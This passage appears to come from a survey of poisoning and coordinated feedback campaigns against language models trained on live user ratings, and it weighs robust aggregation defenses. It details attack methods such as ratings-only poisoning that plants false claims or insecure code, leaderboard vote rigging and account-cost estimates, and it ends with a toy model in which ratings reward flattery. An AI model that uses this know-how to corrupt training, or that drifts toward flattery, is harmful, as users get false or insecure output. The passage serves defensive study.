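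In the drift example, let θ be both the displacement in the attackers' direction and the harm. Each round, the attackers add at most 0.001 and some force removes 1% of the displacement, so θ′ is at most 0.99·θ + 0.001. Choose λ(θ) = 100·θ. Then θ + λ(θ′) − λ(θ) is at most θ + 99·θ + 0.1 − 100·θ = 0.1. The attackers therefore can't average more than 0.1 harm per round in the long run, however they time their pushes.

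The certificate in this example depends on the force that pulls the model back. Bose and colleagues get that force from regularization, a penalty on large parameters. A provider could similarly penalize distance from a reference model, but would have to keep the reference fixed, because a penalty measured from the latest checkpoint exerts no pull at the start of each round. The penalty also limits honest corrections. A correction that pushes the model by 0.002 a round would stop at 0.2 even if users wanted a larger change.

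Unlike momentum, this approach doesn't require knowing which accounts are hostile or whether they stay the same. It requires only a reliable upper limit on the hostile share of the data, which is hard to establish when accounts are easy to create.

Bose and colleagues computed certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which decide using a weighted sum of the inputs. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data hostile, and every attack they tried did less harm than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a reward model trained on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated language model responses. A fixed language model, BERT, turned each response into a list of numbers, and the reward model learned only how to weight them. Poorly chosen learning rates and penalties left the reward model vulnerable to an adaptive attacker,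 while better choices gave much lower certified limits.

A provider could build a reward model this simple, but it would probably predict people's judgments less well than a full neural network. Certificates for deep networks that learn from human feedback remain future work, so the main model in a system like Cursor's has no comparable guarantee.

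## Coordinated feedback campaigns compared with malicious gradients

An outsider who wants to change a model that learns from its users opens accounts, asks questions and rates the answers. When many accounts do this toward the same goal, they form a feedback campaign. Most of the defenses above were instead designed to stop hostile clients in federated learning.

| | Hostile client in federated learning | Feedback campaign against a live-trained model |
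|---|---|---|
| Controls | Every number in its update | Its prompts and ratings, while the model writes the responses |
| Sees | The parameters of each new model, and so the last combined update | The new model's answers |
| Takes part | When the server happens to draw it | Whenever it likes |
| Pays | About $25 for a phone, or the cost of breaking into one and staying hidden | The price of an account, which may be close to nothing, and the time to use it |
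| Leaves behind | A vector, which secure aggregation may hide | A log of everything each account typed and rated |

The campaign has weaker tools and cheaper access. Is it less dangerous? That depends on how much an attacker can do with ratings alone.

### Campaigns against real systems

Gmail lets people mark a message as "not spam", and its filter learns from these reports. Elie Bursztein, then head of anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spam groups had tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is probably the closest precedent for a campaign against a language model that learns from its users, because the spammers used a button that every customer has.

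The better-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. But many of the worst posts appeared because users told Tay to repeat their words, so the episode is weaker evidence about poisoned learning than people often assume.

Researchers have also studied vote rigging on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could identify a target model despite the anonymity and vote for it whenever it appears. For most models, a simple classifier that counts the words in a response could tell with about 95% accuracy whether the target had written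 it.

In a simulation of this attack on 1.7 million real votes, it took 3,127 hostile votes to raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first, although the model already had 47,703 votes. The site picks models at random, so the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts, or about 66 per vote. A campaign against a model trained live on user feedback avoids this overhead because every prompt reaches the target model.

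As of January 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena knew of no actual attempt to rig its votes, and they already had some protection against bots. A second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), also simulated an attack, treating 90% of the historical votes as the existing record and the rest as votes that other people cast during the attack.

### Turning a gradient attack into a data attack

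The equivalence theorem from Farhadkhani and colleagues, which came up earlier, applies to systems in which each user *n* has a personal model θₙ and everyone shares a model ρ. Training minimizes

Σ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

Lₙ measures how badly user *n*'s personal model fits that user's data. The second term pulls the personal models and the shared one together, with a strength set by λ. The theorem needs these conditions:

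- Each Lₙ is convex.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model as close as they like to the one they prefer, whatever the others send.
- The learning rate is constant, and the gradients that the attacker sends settle down to a fixed vector.

Under these conditions, one user can drive the shared model to a chosen target by sending gradients if and only if they can bring it arbitrarily close to that target by supplying data.

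The proof's idea is easiest to see with one parameter. Training sets ρ to the average of the personal models. Suppose four honest users with plenty of data have personal values of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. To drag ρ to −10, a fifth user needs a personal value of −54, the same number as in the first attack on the plain average. This user can't submit −54 directly, but they can keep answering questions as someone whose true value was −54 would, and by the second condition training will eventually give them that personal model.

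The data this takes can be enormous. In linear regression, a single example is enough, but the size of its question has to grow in proportion to the number of users N, and the size of its answer in proportion to N², so a basic outlier check would catch it. If the attacker keeps the questions to a normal size, the number of examples needed grows with N² instead, to roughly ten billion for 100,000 users.

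Attackers gain a lot by choosing their data carefully. In the digit test mentioned earlier, where 2,000 examples outweighed 60,000 honest ones, the attacker used images near the boundary between labels, because a label there carries the most information. Some of these images had impossible pixel values. An attack using only valid images worked equally well but needed far more of them.

Either attack can fail despite the equivalence. If the system penalizes the plain distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead of the squared distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖², no user can pull on the shared model with a force greater than λ, and the shared model becomes the geometric median of the personal models. In the digit test, the gradient attack that took over the model under the squared penalty failed under the plain-distance penalty.

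Farhadkhani and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who consider crafted gradients unrealistic. The two papers are more compatible than they look, because the theorem lets the attacker supply as much data as necessary, while Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning does little harm once the server limits each client's data.

Most of the theorem doesn't apply to language models. A neural network's training loss isn't convex, and swapping two of its neurons changes the parameters without changing any answer, so a user's "preferred parameters" aren't well defined. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the result still roughly applies when a provider trains only the last layer of a network, if the attacker can find inputs that produce any internal representation it wants.

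A provider like Cursor also trains one model for everybody. Two users who want different models can't both have the one they want, so the second condition fails. The nearest match in live training would be a reward model that learns only the weights on fixed features, such as the one Bose and colleagues certified.

### Planting a false claim with ratings alone

As with Tab, ratings can only strengthen or weaken things the model already does. But a chat model will say almost anything if a user asks it to, so an attacker can ask it for a false statement and then rate that statement highly.

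*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears and a thumbs-down when the true one does. The attacker hopes the model will later repeat the false statement to people who ask ordinary questions about the subject.

Asking for a random choice makes each rating count for more. In the toy version of Tab, reinforcing an action that the model takes with probability *q* changes the parameter in proportion to 1 − *q*. The action occurs with probability *q*, so the average effect of one attempt is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). This is largest, at 0.25, when *q* is one half, and only about 0.01 when *q* is 1%. If the model always makes the false statement when asked, *q* is 1 and a thumbs-up has no effect. Real models come fairly close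 to even odds. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 rated responses. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Most runs used KTO, a preference tuning method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The table shows how often the tuned model gave the attacker's answer. In the multiple-choice tests, it chose between a true statement and a false one. In the open-ended tests, it answered in its own words and GPT-4o judged the answer.

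| Attack | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal, attacker writes the training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Made-up animal, ratings only | 51% | No effect |
| Same, with the target question added to the prompt | 65% | No effect |
| False financial news, ratings only | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure code, ratings only | 53% | 60% |
| Made-up animal, ratings only, DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

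Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The figure for news started high because small models readily guess about finance.

The difference between the first row and the next two directly estimates how much it matters that a campaign can't write the responses. In multiple choice, the ratings-only attacker had roughly half to two-thirds of the effect of an attacker who could write them. With open-ended questions, which are how people actually use a chatbot, it had almost no effect on either factual subject, even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the false claim.

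Insecure code was the exception. The researchers trained the model to switch off a security check when fetching data from a website, and it did so in 60% of open-ended solutions. They suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer one of two things it already knows than to make it believe something new. If so, coding assistants would be a better target than general chatbots. One such assistant, Cursor, is trained on live use with rewards for code that users keep.

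The 11% for DPO is far below the 51% or 65% for KTO, although the paper describes the results as comparable. DPO learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and its weak result suggests that the training method matters a great deal. The paper's wording also leaves unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase.

The attack on financial news still reached 73% on a multiple-choice test, up from 34% at the start, when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 clean ones. As with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones push nearly at right angles to it and so don't cancel them. Small batches, with only about 33 examples per step, probably contributed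 too, as they did in the Llama runs.

These experiments have several limits as evidence about a real service:

- The researchers assembled the training examples to simulate user logs and measured separately whether models would go along with the prompts.
- They tested small models and a handful of subjects.
- They didn't try any defense, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

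As a simple first check, a provider could exclude ratings of any response whose text the user dictated in the prompt. This would catch the attack as described, though an attacker could look for subtler ways to get the model to make a false statement.

General ability hardly changed in any of these tests. When the attacker wrote the examples for the made-up animal, the score on a short general-knowledge benchmark fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. As with the backdoors, a regression check would probably miss the attack.

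Hillel and colleagues describe the attacker as a single user, which is possible only if one account can supply hundreds of ratings. If the provider trained on at most five ratings per account, the 100 poisoned ratings in the 73% result would take 20 accounts, and the 200 in the insecure code test would take 40. The run that reached 16% on open-ended questions used 5,000 ratings, which would take 1,000 accounts.

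The cap has to cover the whole period from which the provider draws its training data. If it resets every five-hour round, one account can supply 100 ratings in 20 rounds, or about four days.

### A small group can be a majority on one subject

In the running example, 100 hostile accounts are 0.1% of users. If all of them and 30 honest users rate answers about one uncommon medicine, the attackers supply 100 of the 130 ratings, or 77%. Every robust aggregation rule assumes that attackers are a minority, which is true across the whole service but not among the ratings for this medicine.

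The provider can apply its rule in two ways, and both fail. If it applies a median to the ratings on the medicine, the attackers determine the result because they are the majority there. If it applies a rule to all 100,000 users that treats a group of 100 as outliers, it will also discard the group of 30, just as the trimmed mean discarded small numbers of dosage reports.

Screening for similar accounts, as FoolsGold does, has the same problem, because 30 people who report the same real mistake also resemble one another. The provider again needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a medical reference or a pharmacist's judgment of the responses.

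An attacker can win a majority with few accounts by choosing which subjects to target. Suppose the 100,000 users each rate one answer, spread evenly over 10,000 subjects. Each subject then gets ten honest ratings, so 11 hostile accounts are enough for a majority. With 100 accounts, the attacker could hold a majority on nine subjects at once.

### When real people coordinate

Some groups coordinate openly, for reasons many people would support. In what researchers call algorithmic collective action, people agree to change the data they give a platform so that its model treats them better. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions work on raising prices on ride-hailing platforms and getting more exposure for underrepresented artists on music streaming services.

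*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a model that suggests songs to continue a playlist. Participants inserted one chosen song into their playlists, and the model recommended that song more often. Recommendations for other users stayed largely the same.

The mathematics of collective action is the same as that of an attack. In the standard framework, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2023, a collective makes up a fraction α of the population, and the platform trains on the mixture

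P = α · P* + (1 − α) · P₀

where P* is the collective's modified data and P₀ is everyone else's. Suppose the collective wants to move the model from θ to some target θ*, and let g₀ be the average gradient of everyone else's data. The collective needs data whose average gradient is

−((1 − α)/α) · g₀ + ξ · (θ − θ*)

The first term cancels what the model would have learned from the others, and the second moves it toward the target at a speed set by ξ. For a collective of 0.1%, the factor (1 − α)/α is 999, the same factor the 100 hostile accounts needed to hold the model still under a plain average.

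So defenses against attackers also work against organized citizens. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, examined what happens when the platform trains with differential privacy, clipping each example's gradient and adding noise. They proved that, with high probability, the remaining distance between the model and the collective's target after T steps is at most

(1 − ηB)ᵀ · (starting distance) + (a penalty for the noise)

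Here η is the learning rate, and B grows with the size of the collective and with the clipping threshold. A larger collective reduces the distance faster and is less affected by the noise. Stronger privacy increases the noise penalty. The proof assumes the best case for the collective. Unlike users of a language model, it can watch the model at every step and produce data with exactly the gradient it needs.

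The experiments used résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank marketing records. The collective added a small signal to its own examples, such as an unusual character every 20 words of a résumé, and gave them all the same label. It wanted the model to assign that label to anything carrying the signal, which is what a backdoor does. On all four data sets, the stronger the privacy, the larger the collective had to be to succeed almost every time.

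The noise that provided this protection also made the platform's model less accurate. The collective may want some privacy for its members, who could suffer if the model revealed that they had taken part. Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for blocking collective action, though they found no evidence that any company has done so.

Several groups can also act on the same model at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) points out that groups unaware of each other may clash or reinforce one another. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives bounds on how well each group can do, based on the groups' sizes and how closely their goals align. A group can compute its bound with only partial knowledge of the others. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*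 (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops methods a collective can use to estimate its effect before it acts, since its members may face risks if they change their data. For a campaign against a live-trained model, it is easier to try something and look at the next version.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* separates open coordination from attacks by authenticity, contrasting real people who use a platform deliberately with artificial and sometimes malicious data. That seems like the right place to start, but authenticity combines two separate issues, whether each account belongs to a different person and whether each rating reflects what that person thinks of the answer.

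A hundred patients who organize to report a wrong dosage pass both tests. A seller with 100 fake accounts fails both, while a hundred people whom the seller pays to praise its product are real but insincere. The playlist participants fall in between, since they are real listeners who add a song they might not have chosen otherwise. The provider can partly check whether users are real, but it can rarely check whether they are sincere, since anyone can claim to be.

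There is still a reason to limit sincere groups, because the patients get more influence than people with a different problem who never organized. A model that follows the best-organized groups isn't following its users as a whole. Capping each person's influence handles this fairly well, since the cap applies equally to organized and unorganized users and the provider doesn't have to decide who is sincere. Deleting feedback from everyone who seems to be coordinating would remove the patients' feedback along with the seller's.

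### The price of an identity

A cap on each person's influence works only if the provider can tell people apart. The leaderboard study gives a formula for what a campaign costs. If the attacker needs N actions and each account can perform at most *m*, the cost is

⌈N/m⌉ · (price of an account) + N · (price of an action) + (preparation)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For Chatbot Arena, preparation means training the classifier that recognizes the target model, which costs about $440. Without any limit on accounts, that is almost the whole cost. If the site allowed ten prompts per account, the 206,000 prompts in the earlier example would take 20,600 accounts, which would cost $515,000 at $25 each or $206 at one cent each.

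The study also suggests ignoring votes on reused prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt at about $2.20. This wouldn't help much in live training, where the attacker already knows which model they are talking to and can reword a prompt for almost nothing.

By the same calculation, an attacker needs H + 1 accounts to get a majority on a subject that H honest users have each rated once.

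| Honest users who rate the subject | Cost at one cent per account | Cost at $25 per account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.11 | $275 |
| 30 | $0.31 | $775 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $25,025 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $250,025 |

At one cent, no subject is safe. At $25, popular subjects are well protected and rare ones are still cheap to capture.

A provider can make attacks on rare subjects more expensive by counting each account's rating of a subject only once, however many rounds the account takes part in. If 30 different honest users rate the medicine in each of a month's 144 rounds, the attacker needs 4,321 accounts to outnumber them, and the cost rises from $775 to about $108,000. If the same 30 patients come back every round, the cost stays at $775.

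The provider can also use the price of an account to estimate the attacker fraction δ, which the certificates in the previous section require and which is otherwise mostly guesswork. An attacker with $10,000 can buy 400 accounts at $25 each, or about 0.4% of the users in the running example. At one cent each, the attacker can buy a million accounts, ten times the number of honest users. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, so prices on the open web may well be closer to one cent.

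Requiring a login through a phone number or an established social media account makes attacks more expensive without burdening most honest users, who already have one. The leaderboard study warns that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, which would change the data. Asking for identity documents would probably also drive away some users, possibly including the patients who most want to keep what they take private.

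Identity checks don't stop an attacker who hires real people. The leaderboard study acknowledges that a rich enough attacker could avoid detection entirely by paying many genuine users to vote. The attacker then pays for people's time instead of accounts, and the cost depends on how many ratings the provider accepts from each person.

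## Applying robust aggregation to votes and ratings instead of gradients

Robust rules are easier to apply to ratings than to gradients because a rating is a single number that anyone can understand. Defending at the rating stage also protects the reward model. Each rating belongs to an account, so the provider can check which accounts usually agree.

Since only one person normally sees each response, the provider first has to create something to vote on:

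1. Use a classifier to group responses that give the same answer, such as all those recommending 20 mg of a certain medicine.
2. Keep one rating per account for each answer.
3. Combine these ratings into a score.
4. Use the score as the reward for every response that gave the answer.

This works much better for factual claims and common coding choices than for poems. Errors in the first step also attach people's ratings to answers they never saw.

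Suppose 30 honest users rate a wrong dosage 0 and 100 coordinated accounts rate it 1. The mean is 0.77 and the median is 1, because the coordinated accounts are the majority of raters on this subject. The rules below are meant to do better without knowing which accounts are hostile.

### A median with a pull toward a default

The median is weakest where few people vote. If only one account has rated an answer, its rating is the median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, proposed a regularized median, the number *z* that minimizes

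z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + … + |z − xₙ|

where x₁, …, xₙ are the ratings. Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. Each rating pulls *z* toward itself with a force of 1, and the first term pulls it back toward a default of 0 with a force of z/L. Allouah and colleagues proved that no voter can change the score by more than L, so F hostile voters can change it by at most F·L. This holds even if no honest person has voted. Neither the mean nor the median has any such limit.

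In the dosage example, 100 votes pull up and 30 pull down, so *z* stops where z/L = 70. The score is 70L, capped at 1. It is 0.07 with L = 0.001 and 0.70 with L = 0.01. Once L exceeds about 0.014, the campaign gets the full score of 1, as it does under the median.

This example makes the rule look better than it is because the default happens to be the correct answer. Suppose the default is a neutral 0.5 and L is 0.001. The 30 honest users alone would lower the score to 0.47, and adding the campaign would raise it to 0.57. The campaign can't move the score by more than 0.1, but moving it from 0.5 to 0 would take 500 honest users who all agree. Like a reference model, the default also has to stay fixed, or the campaign could push the score a little further every round.

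People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 5. Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, rescales each voter's scores by comparing them with those of other voters who rated the same items, then takes a regularized median. They proved that it recovers the voters' shared scores, apart from the choice of scale, under three conditions:

- All voters agree once their scales are matched.
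- Any two voters have at least two items in common, and each of them scored those two differently.
- Every item has more than N₀ raters, where N₀ = (8/L) · (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)².

If the true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so N₀ is 128/L. That is 1,280 raters per item at L = 0.1 and 128,000 at L = 0.001, more than all the users in the running example. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so fewer raters might be enough in practice.

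In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers and improved it considerably when there were attackers. When votes were very sparse, a simpler method that rescaled each voter separately and took the median did better. Sparse votes are normal for a live-trained model, and users often disagree about more than the scale.

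### Voters who exaggerate

A campaign may also consist of real people who misstate their opinions to get more influence. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to what they want by misstating their opinion.

The median of single numbers is strategyproof, meaning no one can bring the result closer to their true rating by misreporting it. Suppose four people rate an answer 3, 6, 7 and 8, and you think it deserves a 4. If you rate it 4, the median is 6. If you rate it 0, the median is still 6, and if you rate it 9, the median rises to 7. No group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members, either.

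This property doesn't help with the dosage example, because the 100 accounts report exactly the score they want and the median comes out at that score. A strategyproof rule removes the reason to lie, but someone with more accounts still has more influence on the result.

The geometric median extends the median to several ratings at once, such as accuracy and tone. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a voter can gain by misreporting under this rule. A minority still can't move the result arbitrarily far, but in some specially constructed cases there is no limit to how many times closer one voter can, by lying, bring the result to what they want.

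*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out that moving a vote straight away from the geometric median leaves the result unchanged, because each vote pulls with the same force at any distance. A voter gains instead by changing the direction of the pull. On a polarized issue, the two camps' pulls roughly cancel and barely change when the result shifts a little, so a small extra push moves the result far. A strategic voter therefore puts more weight on the polarized issue than they honestly would.

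El-Mhamdi and colleagues also proved a limit for large groups whose votes come independently from a smooth distribution. Honest voters then end up at most 1 + α times as far from their preferred result as they would with the best possible lie. If Λ measures how much harder it is to move the result in the most resistant direction than in the least resistant one, then α is at least

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1

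and at most Λ − 1. When Λ is 1, α is 0 and lying doesn't help. When Λ is 100, α is at least 4.05, so the guarantee allows a lie to bring the result about five times closer. If everyone responds strategically, people may end up voting only on the most polarized issue. Rescaling the ratings so that votes pull less strongly on that issue would help, but how to find the right rescaling in general is still an open problem.

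Taking separate medians for accuracy and tone is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. It seems the better choice for a provider with a few rating scales. Accounts acting together also violate the assumption that votes are independent, so the limit on α wouldn't cover a coordinated campaign.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach is to give more weight to reliable raters. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) borrows a method for this from crowdsourcing. The method starts with the median answer, scores each participant's reliability by how close they are to it, recomputes the answer with those scores as weights, and repeats. In one example, three workers report a value as 1.72, 1.70 and 1.90, and the true value is 1.72. The average is 1.77, but the third worker is also far from the others on other questions, so the method gives that worker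 less weight and returns 1.72.

The method assumes that fewer than half the participants are hostile. In the dosage example, it would start from a median of 1, treat the 30 honest users as unreliable, and reduce their weight.

Bridging-based ranking looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write notes that add context to posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X has published the algorithm. Its core is a model that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

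predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bₙ + vᵤ · vₙ

Here μ is the overall average, bᵤ is how generously the user rates, and vᵤ and vₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody has to declare one. The note's score is bₙ, the approval that viewpoints can't explain. The original version penalized the *b* terms more heavily than the *v* terms during fitting, so it attributed approval to shared viewpoints where it could. X showed a note if bₙ was above about 0.40.

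To see how this would work in the dosage example, suppose for simplicity that every user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1, the honest users split evenly, and μ and bᵤ are zero. Without the penalties, the answer's score is the average of the two sides' mean ratings. If the 100 hostile accounts have always voted with one side, that side's mean is 100/115 = 0.87, the other side's is 0, and the score is 0.43. Adding more accounts on the same side cannot raise it above 0.5. The table compares the rules.

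| Rule | Score of the wrong dosage |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 |
| Median | 1 |
| Regularized median, L = 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Regularized median, L = 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Bridging, hostile accounts have a history on one side | 0.43 |
| Bridging, hostile accounts have a history on both sides, 50 each | 0.77 |
| Bridging, hostile accounts are new and count as neutral | 0.77 |
| Bridging, accounts without a history don't count | 0 |

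The formula alone doesn't protect against new accounts. An account with no history has a viewpoint near zero, so its approval adds directly to the score. Community Notes guards against this by requiring a history before an account's ratings count, but an attacker can get around that by having half the accounts vote with one side and half with the other for a few weeks. Like momentum, the history requirement makes an attack slower and harder but doesn't cap the damage.

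Researchers at Twitter reported in 2022 that people who saw notes selected this way were less likely to reshare the posts. This is evidence that bridging finds useful notes, but it doesn't show that bridging would resist a determined campaign to manipulate model training.

Bridging gives little guidance on contested matters. If one side likes an answer and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term accounts for the ratings, and the answer gets little or no credit. On Community Notes, the post then appears without a note. A language model still has to answer, so it would keep whatever it learned before live training. The provider would also have to estimate its users' viewpoints, which many of them might not welcome.

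Bridging is less likely than the regularized median to discard rare complaints. It can count the 30 patients' complaint despite their small number, as long as they come from both sides, and there is no obvious reason that the users of one medicine would all share a viewpoint.

### Learning from corrupted or strategic comparisons

Most preference data consists of comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method fits a reward model so that the probability of someone preferring response *a* to response *b* is

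1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

where *r* is the reward. It pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that if preferences depend linearly on fixed features of the responses, the resulting model affects people's welfare as though it answered each question by picking a random rater and following that person's choice. In the dosage example, if the question had a feature of its own, the model would choose the wrong answer 77% of the time.

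Some researchers have designed learning methods that tolerate false labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites three papers from 2024 that assume an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the data. Two of those papers consider only flipped choices. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an adversary sees each true label and can flip at most C of them. In this setting, which is close to live use, the learner knows C but gets only one label for each attempt, so it can't check that label against another.

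A provider could estimate C from the price of accounts. With 100 hostile accounts and at most five ratings per account, C is 500 out of the 500,000 ratings that 100,000 users could give. But the hostile accounts may all rate answers about one medicine, and if up to 100 of the 130 ratings for that medicine could be false, no learning method can identify the honest answer.

Other work assumes that every rater is real and wants the model to suit them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters. Rater 1 cares only about the first quality of a response and rater 2 only about the second:

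| Response | First quality | Second quality | Total if both are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *b* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a method that maximizes total satisfaction picks *a*, and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second quality as much as rater 2 likes it, their preferences on that quality cancel out. The method then picks *b*, rater 1 gets 0.75, and rater 2 gets nothing.

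They proved that one strategic rater can make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But they also proved that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among *k* raters, which is less than 1% with 130 raters. The proof uses a classical voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. In some cases, both give bad results for nearly everyone.

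Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. If there are *d* features and each rater makes *n* comparisons, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n). The loss in average satisfaction is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

with further factors for how well each person's comparisons cover the possible responses. With 130 raters and 15 features, each person would have to make about 250,000 comparisons before the second term fell to 1. The true loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee means little for users who rate a few responses a month. The method also assumes that the provider can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for a language model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly settles for a limit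 on what groups can gain by misreporting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found simpler strategyproof rules by holding a separate vote on each question and ignoring how strongly people feel. One such rule is to follow a random rater, which a single trained model can imitate. But under these rules, if 95 people slightly prefer answers without an allergy warning and five badly need one, the vote goes against the five.

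The researchers also calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, describing each response with 15 features. Under pooled RLHF, under the random-rater rule and even under the rule that maximized total satisfaction, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum fixed this but lowered average satisfaction. The guarantee gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so an attacker might gain influence by pretending to be one of them.

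All these results assume that each account belongs to a different person. If the provider follows a randomly chosen account and the attacker owns 100 of the 130 accounts, truthful voting is still everyone's best strategy, but the attacker decides the outcome 77% of the time.

### What experiments on language models have tested

The most direct evidence is about undefended ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on it.

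The damage was hard to see in the smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse responses had halved by the time 16% were flipped, and the larger model's gap had halved by 33%. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. According to the reward model trained on unflipped labels, a model trained with half its labels flipped picked no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew.

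The damage also depends on which labels an attacker flips. Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls reversed 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences, while flipping the 30% with the clearest winners reversed 23%. A provider that checks only for obviously wrong ratings would miss the more damaging ones.

Some methods try to estimate the quality of each person's ratings. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses differences in performance between models to filter and weight preferences from unvetted users. As with the influence limiter, an attacker could probably earn a good score on other subjects before submitting malicious ratings on the target subject.

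Every rule in this section also assumes that an honest rating reflects a stable opinion, but it often doesn't. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The result of a vote can therefore depend on whose ratings the provider keeps, even when nobody is attacking.

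Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model trains on ratings combined by a regularized median or a bridging score while a campaign attacks it. A small test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could repeat the ratings-only attack by Hillel and colleagues, assign the ratings to simulated accounts, combine the ratings for each answer, and see whether the model still learned to write insecure code.

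## Harm that comes from honest feedback

Robust aggregation rules all aim at the same target, the average of the honest updates. Their guarantees limit how far a rule's output can be from that average, but they simply assume that the average is a good update. (FLTrust is a partial exception, because it compares updates with the provider's own data.)

The assumption is reasonable for a phone keyboard, because the correct next word is whatever the person typed, so honest data can hardly be wrong. But a rating records whether someone liked an answer, and people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

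Consider a toy model that gives opinions on people's plans. Its answer is flattering with probability *q* and frank otherwise. Every user is honest, and they give a thumbs-up to 54% of the flattering answers and 50% of the frank ones. A thumbs-up earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. If *q* starts at one half and the gradient works as in the toy version of Tab, a thumbs-up for flattery contributes +0.5, a thumbs-up for frankness contributes −0.5, and everything else contributes nothing. The average update is

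0.5 × 0.54 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.5 = +0.01

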